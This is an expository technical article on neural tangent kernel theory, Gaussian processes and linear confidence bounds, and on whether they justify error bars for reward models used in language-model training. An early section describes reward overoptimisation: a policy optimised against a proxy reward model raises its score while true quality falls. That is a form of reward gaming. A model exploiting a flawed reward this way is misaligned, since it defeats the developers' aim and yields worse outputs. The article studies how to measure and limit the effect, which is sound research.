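# The neural tangent kernel theory of uncertainty in very wide networks, and what it supports for practical networks

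## Reward models, error bars and the linear case

The neural tangent kernel describes mathematically how very wide neural networks learn. At infinite width, training a network becomes a classical form of regression, and the uncertainty of its predictions has an exact formula. Researchers have since applied that formula to finite networks and, in 2024, to reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. Most of the assumptions behind the resulting error bars also appear in linear regression, where they are much easier to inspect.

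### Networks, kernels and Gaussian processes

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that passes an input $x$ through successive layers of simple units and returns one or more numbers. The parameters $\theta$ are the adjustable weights on the connections between units; a large language model has billions of them. The width is the number of units in each hidden layer, between the input and output. Training means finding parameters that give a small loss, which is a measure of how poorly the network fits the data. Training usually relies on the gradient of the loss, the list of its partial derivatives with respect to every parameter. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so the training algorithm takes a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this many thousands of times.

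One can also take the gradient of the network's output instead of its loss. This gives a long vector for each input. If two inputs have similar vectors, a training step that raises the output at one also raises it at the other. The inner product of two such vectors is the neural tangent kernel.

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. For example, the squared-exponential kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/\gamma^2)$ equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Formally, the matrix of kernel values for any finite set of inputs must have no negative eigenvalues (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). Such kernels are called "positive definite" even though this condition allows eigenvalues of zero. The term is stricter when applied to a matrix, where it means that all eigenvalues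 are above zero and the matrix therefore has an inverse.

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution, with covariance given by the kernel. Conditioning on observed data gives another Gaussian process. Its mean serves as the prediction and its standard deviation as the uncertainty, which is small near the data and large far from it. Kernel ridge regression, which looks for a smooth function close to the data and involves no random function, gives the same mean. Kanagawa and colleagues also interpret the standard deviation as a worst-case error. With noiseless data, it equals the largest error the method can make on any function whose RKHS norm, a measure of complexity defined by the kernel, is at most one. The standard deviation can therefore provide a guaranteed error bound as well as express a belief, provided the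 true function's RKHS norm can be bounded.

### How a reward model learns, and why its errors matter

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. People are poor at assigning such scores directly but can say which of two responses they prefer, so the training data consist of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two:

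$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance either way, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

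Only differences enter this loss. Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, so comparisons can never settle the absolute level of a score.

Developers then optimise a policy, the language model that writes the responses, to score highly. They may use reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the top score. Both methods favour good responses, but also ones that the reward model overrates. Past some point, true quality falls while the score keeps rising, which is called reward overoptimisation.

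In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Both curves rise and then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4.

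In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward fell as the proxy score rose, so the proxy's errors cannot have been simple independent Gaussian noise. If they had been, the expected gold reward would have risen by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy score, equal to the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. An error bar of the same width everywhere would not help, because subtracting a constant from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A developer needs an estimate of where the reward model is unreliable.

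Sparse data are one source of such local errors. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three options with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times, and with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, the loss keeps falling as its fitted reward grows without limit, and a policy optimised against the fitted rewards chooses the third option, even though its true reward is 0.

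More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward achievable with any amount of best-of-$n$ selection grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons (not the matrix called $M$ below). Over the whole range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by only about 40%. A plain $\log M$ fits almost as well for their smallest proxy, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

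The alternative is pessimism, which ranks responses by the lower end of an interval instead of its centre, and so depends on having a good interval. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that, for some problems with linear rewards, a policy that maximises the fitted rewards stays at least 0.1 short of the optimum in expectation, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as long as the data cover the responses that matter.

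### Three things that all go by the name of uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing these methods, writes the intervals in a common form, $r(x,y) \pm \beta\, u(x,y)$, where $u$ is an uncertainty estimate and $\beta$ is a multiplier. The shared notation is convenient, but it hides that $u$ can stand for quite different things.

The true reward is a fixed number, and a confidence interval for it depends on random data. If we collected new data many times and computed a 95% interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true reward. The fraction that contain it is called the procedure's coverage.

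A 95% Bayesian credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability, which comes from updating a prior distribution over possible reward functions on the data. If the true reward function were drawn from the prior, these intervals would contain the true reward 95% of the time, on average over those draws. This coverage isn't guaranteed for any particular reward function, and a prior that puts little weight near the true one can produce narrow intervals that miss the true reward.

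Ensemble spread is the standard deviation of the predictions of several networks trained from different random initialisations. It directly measures how much the predictions depend on the starting point. Members that share an architecture and a dataset can make the same mistake. Their rewards may also differ by arbitrary constants, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. These offsets would inflate the spread, so *RewardUQ* adds a term to the loss that centres the rewards. Turning the spread into either kind of interval requires a theoretical justification, which the neural tangent kernel provides for very wide networks.

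Uncertainty also divides into epistemic uncertainty and label noise. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the reward function, which more data reduces. Label noise is the randomness of the annotator's choice, which more data doesn't change. If two responses differ in reward by 1, annotators will still pick the worse one 27% of the time. Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model so that 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless ones. The achievable reward still grew with the data, about as slowly as before, though the fitted curve matched the results somewhat less closely. Labels that are individually unreliable can therefore still determine a reward function. An error bar meant to restrain a policy should track epistemic uncertainty, because a close call between two responses whose rewards are well known is no reason for caution.

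### Elliptical uncertainty

Suppose each response comes with a feature vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, and that the reward is linear in it, $r = z^\top w^*$, for some unknown weights $w^*$. To keep the algebra short, let the data be noisy scores $s_i = z_i^\top w^* + \varepsilon_i$ instead of comparisons. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$, which gives

$$\hat w = M^{-1}\sum_i z_i s_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top.$$

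The matrix $M$ records how much data point in each direction. Substituting the model for $s_i$ leaves the error in the weights,

$$\hat w - w^* = M^{-1}\Big(\sum_i z_i\varepsilon_i - \lambda w^*\Big),$$

with one part due to noise and one due to the penalty, which shrinks the estimate towards zero. Now take a prediction at any $z$. Inserting $M^{-1/2}M^{1/2}$ and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

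$$|z^\top(\hat w - w^*)| = |(M^{-1/2}z)^\top M^{1/2}(\hat w - w^*)| \le \sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}\;\cdot\;\|\hat w - w^*\|_M ,$$

where $\|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}$ is the $M$-norm. The first factor is the elliptical uncertainty $u(z)$. It depends on the features alone and can be computed before anyone sees a label. The second factor is a single number for the whole problem, so one bound on the weights bounds every prediction at once. That uniformity is exactly what optimisation calls for, since the policy picks its responses after the fit and will pick the overrated ones. Nor does the step waste anything: Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, point out that the $M$-norm error equals the largest ratio of prediction error to $u(z)$ over all $z$.

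They also bound it. If $\|w^*\| \le S$ and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all sample sizes simultaneously,

$$\|\hat w - w^*\|_M \le R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(M)^{1/2}}{\lambda^{d/2}\,\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S.$$

The proof starts from the accumulated noise, $G=\sum_i z_i\varepsilon_i$. For any fixed direction $\nu$, the quantity $\exp(\nu^\top G/R - \tfrac12 \nu^\top(M-\lambda I)\nu)$ starts at 1, and each new observation lowers its expected value or leaves it unchanged, so its mean never exceeds 1. Averaging the quantity over Gaussian random $\nu$ accounts for the size of $G$ in all directions and produces the determinants. Markov's inequality then turns the bound on the mean into a bound on the probability that $G$ is large.

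A small example shows the shape of the result. Let $\lambda = 1$ and let all 99 observations sit at $z = (1,0)$. Then $M = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, and $u$ is $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$ at $(1,0)$ and 1 at $(0,1)$, where there are no data. With $R = S = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the bound on the weights is $\sqrt{2\log 200} + 1 \approx 4.26$. The same example separates the meanings of uncertainty:

| | at (1,0) | at (0,1) |
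|---|---|---|
| Elliptical uncertainty | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 95% confidence interval, half-width | 0.43 | 4.26 |
| 95% credible interval, half-width | 0.20 | 1.96 |
| Ensemble spread | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The credible interval assumes a standard normal prior on each weight and unit Gaussian noise, so $u(z)$ is exactly the posterior standard deviation. In the ensemble, each member's penalty pulls its weights towards its own starting point, drawn from a standard normal, instead of towards zero. All the methods give more uncertainty at $(0,1)$ than at $(1,0)$, but by different amounts. The ensemble's spread at $(1,0)$ is a tenth of the elliptical value, because every member fits the same noisy labels and the spread reflects only the remaining influence of the starting points. The confidence interval, by contrast, is too wide. At $(0,1)$ the ridge estimate is exactly zero and the true weight is at most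 1 in size, so the error cannot exceed 1, but the bound is 4.26.

For comparisons, the construction is much the same, with differences $z^+ - z^-$ in place of $z$. Zhu and colleagues (2023) bound the weight error in a norm built from those differences. The curvature of the logistic loss gives each comparison a weight of at most 1/4, but *RewardUQ*, following earlier work, drops these comparison weights to save computation. This cuts the uncertainty to half or less of its weighted value in directions with plenty of data but doesn't change it in directions with none, so no single multiplier $\beta$ can correct it everywhere.

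### What the linear guarantee needs

The bound holds at any sample size, but only under its conditions, one of which is that the expected reward is linear in the features. If two responses share the feature vector $(1,0)$ and their true rewards differ by 1, an interval of half-width 0.43 cannot contain both rewards, and more data will only narrow it.

The noise must average to zero given everything that came before, and its tails must be light. Preference labels take only two values, so their noise is bounded and meets the second condition. The first condition requires that the Bradley-Terry model accurately describe how annotators choose. Someone also has to supply values for $R$ and $S$.

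The last condition is that each feature vector must be fixed before the noise in its own label is drawn. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) includes the same requirement in a recent version of the lemma. Features may depend on earlier labels, so an experimenter can use previous answers to choose the next response to label. To see how the interval can fail when features depend on their own labels, suppose the labels are 99 coin flips of $+1$ or $-1$ with no relation to the inputs, and training has made a single feature equal to the label on every training example. With $\lambda = 1$, ridge regression returns a weight of 0.99, but the true weight is 0. $M$ is 100, so the elliptical uncertainty at $z = 1$ is again 0.1 and the nominal 95% interval again has half-width 0.43, less than half the actual error of 0.99.

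Reward models fall somewhere between that caricature and the theorem. Zhu and colleagues use the output of a pretrained language model, with its last layer removed, as features and assume that these stay fixed. They note in a footnote that reward training can also change the features in InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model.

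## From infinitely wide networks to the neural tangent kernel, 1994 to 2020

Error bars from linear regression require features that stay fixed during fitting, but the features inside a neural network normally change as it trains. With suitable scaling, however, a very wide network trains like a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output at the random starting weights. Researchers first worked out what such a network computes before training, but they did not work out how training changes it until 2018.

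### Random networks as Gaussian processes

Radford Neal took the first step in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, a 1994 technical report at the University of Toronto. Consider a network with one hidden layer and random weights,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\phi(b_j^\top x).$$

Here $m$ is the width and $\phi$ is the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU, $\max(0,t)$. Unit $j$ has input weights $b_j$ and an output weight $a_j$, all independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For any one input, the output is a sum of $m$ independent terms with mean zero, so its distribution approaches a normal one as $m$ grows, by the central limit theorem. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ keeps the variance from growing as well. The theorem applies jointly to any finite set of inputs, which makes the limiting random function a Gaussian process. Its covariance is

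$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(b^\top x)\,\phi(b^\top x')\big],$$

because products of terms from different units average to zero. This covariance is the NNGP kernel, short for neural network Gaussian process.

A second hidden layer complicates the argument because its units all take the same first-layer outputs as inputs, so they depend on one another at any finite width. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) gave a recursion for the kernel of a deep network, and Matthews, Hron and colleagues (2018) treated the limit formally in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) gave a short proof in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that works up through the layers. If we hold one layer's outputs fixed, the inputs to the next layer's units are independent Gaussians, and their covariance is an average over the units of the layer below. As that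 layer widens, the average converges to a value that doesn't depend on the particular outputs. The units above therefore become independent even when the outputs aren't held fixed, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

Let $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ be the variances of the weights and of the biases, which are constants added to each unit's input. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, the recursion is

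$$K^{1}(x,x') = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}\,x^\top x' + \sigma_b^2, \qquad K^{l+1}(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(v)] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $(u,v)$ is a pair of Gaussian variables with mean zero, variances $K^l(x,x)$ and $K^l(x',x')$, and covariance $K^l(x,x')$. The network's depth determines how many times to apply the second formula.

For ReLU units the expectation has an exact form. Take $\sigma_w^2=2$, no biases, and inputs scaled so that $K^1(x,x)=1$. If two inputs lie at an angle $\omega$, then

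$$K^2(x,x') = \frac{\sin\omega + (\pi-\omega)\cos\omega}{\pi}.$$

For two perpendicular inputs, $K^1=0$, $K^2=0.32$ and $K^3=0.49$, while the variance stays at 1 in every layer. So each additional layer raises the correlation between the outputs at different inputs.

### The kernel inside gradient descent

None of this involves training. The main results of Jacot and colleagues concern what gradient descent does to such a network. Suppose there are $N$ training inputs $x_i$ and the loss is $L=\sum_i \ell_i(f(x_i))$, where $\ell_i$ measures the misfit on example $i$. Gradient flow is an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It changes the parameters at the rate

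$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i'(f_t(x_i))\,\nabla_\theta f_t(x_i).$$

By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$, whether or not it is in the training set, then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = \nabla_\theta f_t(x)^\top\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\ell_i'(f_t(x_i)), \qquad \Theta_t(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f_t(x)^\top\nabla_\theta f_t(x').$$

The function $\Theta_t$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The equation is exact for any differentiable network of any width, but it isn't yet very useful, because $\Theta_t$ depends on the current parameters and so is random at the start and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that both difficulties disappear at infinite width.

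The two-layer network above shows why. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_j} = \frac{\phi(b_j^\top x)}{\sqrt m}, \qquad \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial b_j} = \frac{a_j\,\phi'(b_j^\top x)\,x}{\sqrt m},$$

so the kernel at the start is

$$\Theta_0(x,x') = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Big[\phi(b_j^\top x)\phi(b_j^\top x') + a_j^2\,\phi'(b_j^\top x)\phi'(b_j^\top x')\,x^\top x'\Big].$$

This is an average over $m$ independent units, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expected value, with random deviations of order $1/\sqrt m$. The part that comes from the output weights converges to the NNGP kernel, and the rest comes from the input weights.

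### Why the weights hardly move

Every derivative in this network has a factor of $1/\sqrt m$, so over a fixed training time each weight moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$. To first order, the change in the output is the sum, over all weights, of the derivative times the movement. Each product is of order $1/m$, and the number of weights is proportional to $m$. With a single training example, every product at that example is a squared derivative times the same error, so the products all have the same sign and their sum is of order 1. At a width of 10,000, a typical weight starts at a size of about 1 and moves by roughly 0.01, while the output moves by roughly 1.

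The output before training is also of order 1, but for a different reason. It is a sum of $m$ terms of order $1/\sqrt m$, which is much larger than $1/m$, but the terms have random signs and mostly cancel.

These small movements have little effect on the kernel. If $\phi$ is smooth, each unit's term in the average changes by order $1/\sqrt m$, so the average changes by at most that order. In this example, the average changes only by order $1/m$, because most of the changes cancel across units. They cancel because, to first order, the change in unit $j$'s term is an odd function of $a_j$, and $a_j$ is as likely to be positive as negative.

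Much the same count applies to the network's curvature. Its second derivatives with respect to one unit's weights are of order $1/\sqrt m$, and the squared movements are of order $1/m$. Over $m$ units, the second-order change in the output is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$, which vanishes as the width grows. The network therefore approaches its linearisation,

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

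This function can be highly nonlinear in the input $x$, but it is linear in the parameters. Its feature vector is $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which depends only on the input and the random initial parameters $\theta_0$, not on the training labels. The linearised network therefore satisfies the requirement that features be fixed before the label noise is drawn.

For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues obtained the limiting kernel from a second recursion that runs alongside the first:

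$$\Theta^1 = K^1, \qquad \Theta^{l+1}(x,x') = K^{l+1}(x,x') + \sigma_w^2\,\Theta^l(x,x')\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)].$$

The term $K^{l+1}$ is the contribution of the last layer's weights, and the other term carries forward the contributions of the layers below. The proof that the kernel stays constant requires an activation function with bounded first and second derivatives. It also sends the widths to infinity one layer at a time and holds the training time fixed. The ReLU fails the smoothness condition because it has a kink at zero, but Jacot and colleagues think the condition is probably unnecessary, and they used ReLU networks in their experiments.

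The kernel freezes because of the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling as well as the width. If we replace $1/\sqrt m$ with $1/m$ in the two-layer network and multiply the learning rate by $m$, the output still moves by order 1. Each derivative is now of order $1/m$, so each weight also moves by order 1, and the hidden units change substantially. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, distinguish their setting from "mean-field" analyses that use this $1/m$ scaling.

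In the $1/\sqrt m$ version, called NTK scaling, the weights have variance of order 1 and an explicit factor reduces each layer's output. Most practical code omits the factor and gives the weights a variance proportional to $1/m$. The two versions represent the same functions. Lee and colleagues showed that they also train identically if the learning rate in the practical version shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ and the NTK version uses matching rates for each layer. The kernel regime therefore depends on how the learning rate scales with width as well as on the starting weights.

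### From the starting weights to kernel regression

With a fixed kernel and squared loss, the training equation has an exact solution. Let $\ell_i(f)=\tfrac12(f-s_i)^2$, where $s_i$ is the label. Write $f_t(X)$ for the vector of outputs on the training inputs, $s$ for the vector of labels, and $\Theta$ for the NTK matrix. Then

$$\frac{d f_t(X)}{dt} = -\Theta\,(f_t(X)-s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f_t(X)-s = e^{-\Theta t}\,(f_0(X)-s).$$

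The error along each eigenvector of $\Theta$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. For 512 MNIST images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, using a loss averaged over the images. The error along the first eigenvector, which is almost a constant function, halves every 15 units of time, while the error along the second takes about 640 units to halve. Stopping early therefore fits some patterns closely and others hardly at all. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop early, since the slow directions are often the noisier ones.

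Integrating the equation for a general input gives

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta t}\big)\big(s-f_0(X)\big),$$

where $\Theta(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. As training continues without end, the exponential vanishes and the output becomes

$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}s \;+\; \big[f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}f_0(X)\big].$$

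The inverse exists only if the NTK matrix is positive definite, which needs a separate proof. The term with the labels is kernel ridge regression in the limit where the penalty goes to zero. The term in brackets is the remaining effect of the random initialization. It is zero at every training input because the trained network fits those labels exactly, but elsewhere it varies between networks and produces the ensemble spread.

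Suppose the ReLU network from the earlier example, with one hidden layer, is trained on a single example $x_1$ with label 1, and its outputs start at zero. Its final prediction at $x$ is then $\Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$. Training only the last layer gives the same formula with the NNGP kernel in place of the NTK.

| Angle between $x$ and the training input | NNGP kernel | NTK | Prediction after training the last layer | Prediction after training all layers |
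|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Both procedures fit the training example perfectly, but training all layers makes the example's influence fall off faster as the angle increases. An uncertainty formula based on last-layer features alone therefore describes a different model from one based on the full gradient, even in the infinite-width limit.

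### Tests on finite networks

Jacot and colleagues proved their constancy result for any fixed training time. For squared loss, Lee and colleagues proved a version that holds for all times at once. It assumes that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of the limiting NTK matrix is above zero and that the learning rate is below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. With high probability over the starting weights, the network's output at any given input of norm at most 1 then stays within order $1/\sqrt m$ of the linearised network's output throughout training.

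The proof has to show that small changes in the kernel don't add up to a large one over a long training run. As long as the kernel stays close to its starting value, the training error shrinks exponentially. The weights then travel only a finite total distance, however long training continues, and at large width this distance is too short to change the kernel much. The kernel therefore stays close to its starting value, which in turn keeps the error shrinking exponentially.

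The theorem gives the kernel's change only up to a constant factor, so Lee and colleagues also measured it in experiments. They trained networks with three hidden ReLU layers on 128 MNIST images for $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) steps at various widths. The relative change in the input and output weights fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, and that in the weights between hidden layers fell faster, in proportion to $1/m$. The change in the empirical NTK was also closer to $1/m$ than to the theorem's $1/\sqrt m$, which agrees with the cancellation in the two-layer example.

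At the start of training, the empirical NTK differs from the infinite-width kernel by order $1/\sqrt m$. For these wide networks, randomness in the starting weights was therefore a larger source of error than any movement during training. Accordingly, Lee and colleagues predicted a finite network's training more accurately with its own starting kernel than with the infinite-width kernel.

They then compared trained networks directly with their linearisations:

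| Network | Width | Training data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 hidden ReLU layers | 2,048 | 256 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared |
| Convolutional, 3 hidden tanh layers | 512 channels | 128 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared |
| Wide residual network | 1,024 channels | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Squared |
| Fully connected, 2 hidden ReLU layers | 2,048 | 50,000 MNIST images | Cross-entropy |

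CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification, and the logistic loss is its two-class case. Lee and colleagues report good agreement in all four comparisons. The comparison with the residual network is the most persuasive because it used the full dataset, small batches and momentum, which is a common modification of gradient descent that the main theorem doesn't cover.

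The conditions were still favourable. Lee and colleagues chose learning rates small enough for the continuous-time approximation to hold, and they modified the residual network to have the same number of channels in every layer. The gap between a network and its linearisation shrank with width but grew with the size of the dataset, which they varied from 32 to 4,096 examples, so no single width is enough for every problem. The experiments show that networks of a feasible size can train in the kernel regime, but not that networks in ordinary use do. Lee and colleagues suggest that some layers of modern networks may operate far from this regime.

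### Transformers and other architectures

A language model is a transformer, a network whose attention layers combine information from different positions in a text. Jacot and colleagues' layer-by-layer proof applies to fully connected networks and is hard to adapt to architectures that use the same weights in several places, as transformers do.

Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, proved that the NTK converges to a deterministic limit as width grows for any network whose forward and gradient computations both consist of matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions applied coordinate by coordinate. This includes convolutional and recurrent networks, as well as networks with skip connections, layer normalisation or attention. When such a network is wide, the coordinates of each hidden vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, so the inner product of two hidden vectors,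 divided by the width, converges to an expected value. The NTK converges because it is a finite sum of products of these inner products. Yang calculated the limit for a transformer, a recurrent network and a network with batch normalisation, and checked it against simulations at widths from 64 to 8,192.

The theorem still assumes NTK scaling and independent Gaussian starting weights. The network's nonlinear functions, including the derivatives used to compute the gradient, may grow no faster than a polynomial. The output layer's weights must also have mean zero, be independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network.

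That last condition matters because the gradient computation uses the transposes of the forward computation's weight matrices, yet the simple formulas for the kernel treat each matrix and its transpose as independent. Yang showed that random output weights make this shortcut valid, because their random signs cancel the correlations between each matrix and its transpose. He also constructed a network that violates the condition by outputting a plain average of its last hidden layer. For one of its gradient vectors, the shortcut gives coordinates with mean 0, but the true mean is 2.

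A reward model with a new, randomly initialised final layer can meet the theorem's condition on output weights. But its other weights come from pretraining and aren't independent Gaussian draws, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply.

Yang's theorem also describes the kernel only before training. Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, extended the result to training for the same architectures, showing that each step of stochastic gradient descent changes the output as the limiting NTK predicts. After a single step, the weight matrices and their transposes are no longer effectively independent, so the earlier shortcut fails and the proof must track their correlation. The result applies when the depth, the data and the training time stay fixed as the width grows. It establishes convergence but gives no rate, so it can't be used to estimate how wide a particular transformer would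 have to be.

### What changes with comparisons

The kernel can stay constant under other losses, but the exact solution above is specific to squared loss. In Bradley-Terry training, let $g_i = r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)$ be the fitted reward difference for comparison $i$. The derivative of its loss, $-\log\sigma(g_i)$, is $-\sigma(-g_i)$, where $\sigma(-g_i)$ is the probability that the model still assigns to the opposite choice. With the total loss and a fixed kernel, the differences follow

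$$\frac{dg_i}{dt} = \sum_{j} H_{ij}\,\sigma(-g_j),$$

$$H_{ij} = \Theta(z_i^+,z_j^+) - \Theta(z_i^+,z_j^-) - \Theta(z_i^-,z_j^+) + \Theta(z_i^-,z_j^-),$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ stand for the prompt together with the preferred and the rejected response. The matrix $H$ is the NTK matrix of the reward differences. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, these equations generally have no closed-form solution. Lee and colleagues faced the same difficulty with cross-entropy and solved the linearised equations numerically.

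A single comparison can be solved by hand. If the difference $g$ starts at zero, then $g+e^g = Ht+1$. The difference reaches 2.2 at $Ht=10$, 4.6 at $Ht=100$ and 6.9 at $Ht=1000$, and keeps growing with the logarithm of the training time. Squared loss would have reduced the initial error by a factor of more than 20,000 by $Ht=10$.

The growth never stops because the loss has no finite minimiser, as in Zhu and colleagues' example of an option that wins its only comparison. The same is true whenever some reward function ranks every training pair in the recorded order, because doubling all its values lowers every term of the loss. Statisticians call such data separable, and in the kernel regime the data are normally separable. If the NTK matrix is positive definite, the linearised network can take any values on the training inputs. It can therefore reproduce every recorded choice, including the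 annotators' mistakes, if no response appears in more than one comparison. The loss has a finite minimiser only if the data conflict, as when two annotators disagree about the same pair.

The theory's guarantee therefore depends on training time. The factor $\sigma(-g_i)$ never exceeds 1, so the total training signal over any fixed period is bounded, as the constancy theorem of Jacot and colleagues requires. A wide enough network will then stay in the kernel regime for that period. But the argument for all times fails because it relies on errors that shrink exponentially. With one comparison, the logistic error shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$, and the sum of such errors over time is infinite. The weights of the linearised network therefore move arbitrarily far from their initial values, and a network of fixed width has no guarantee of staying near its linearisation. In the cross-entropy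 experiments of Lee and colleagues, the gap between the network and its linearisation could become large late in training, especially in narrower networks, and greater width delayed it.

A developer can stop training early or add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ that keeps the parameters near their starting point. For one comparison with $g$ starting at zero, the penalised solution satisfies $g = (H/\lambda)\,\sigma(-g)$. With the same data, the difference $g$ is 0.40 when $\lambda = H$ and 3.4 when $\lambda = H/100$. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the fitted reward also depends nonlinearly on the network's random starting output, so the Gaussian formulas can hold only as an approximation. That dependence is linear under squared loss, which is why the predictions of infinitely wide networks stay Gaussian throughout training.

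## The positive-definiteness assumption

The formula for a fully trained wide network contains the inverse of the NTK matrix, which exists only if the matrix is positive definite. Papers that build on the theory often list this as an assumption, but it is a theorem for most fully connected networks, provided no input appears twice. Positive definiteness only means that the smallest eigenvalue is above zero, though, and how useful the later results are depends on how large it is.

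### What the assumption excludes

Take inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and any coefficients $u_1,\dots,u_N$. By the definition of the NTK,

$$u^\top\Theta u=\sum_{i,j}u_iu_j\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x_j)=\Big\|\sum_i u_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\Big\|^2\ge 0.$$

An NTK matrix therefore never has a negative eigenvalue. The same holds at infinite width, because a limit of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. The assumption excludes only zero eigenvalues, which occur when some weighted sum of the gradient vectors is zero. A repeated input causes this, because its two copies have identical gradients, whose difference is zero.

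The assumption can apply to a kernel matrix or to the kernel itself. For a matrix, it concerns one list of inputs and can be checked by computing eigenvalues. A kernel is strictly positive definite on a domain, such as the unit sphere, if every finite set of distinct inputs from the domain gives a positive definite matrix. A kernel that fails this condition for a few sets of inputs may still give a positive definite matrix on a particular dataset.

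### When it is a theorem

Jacot and colleagues proved that the infinite-width NTK is strictly positive definite on the unit sphere. Their proof applies to networks with biases, at least one hidden layer, and a non-polynomial activation function whose slope is bounded.

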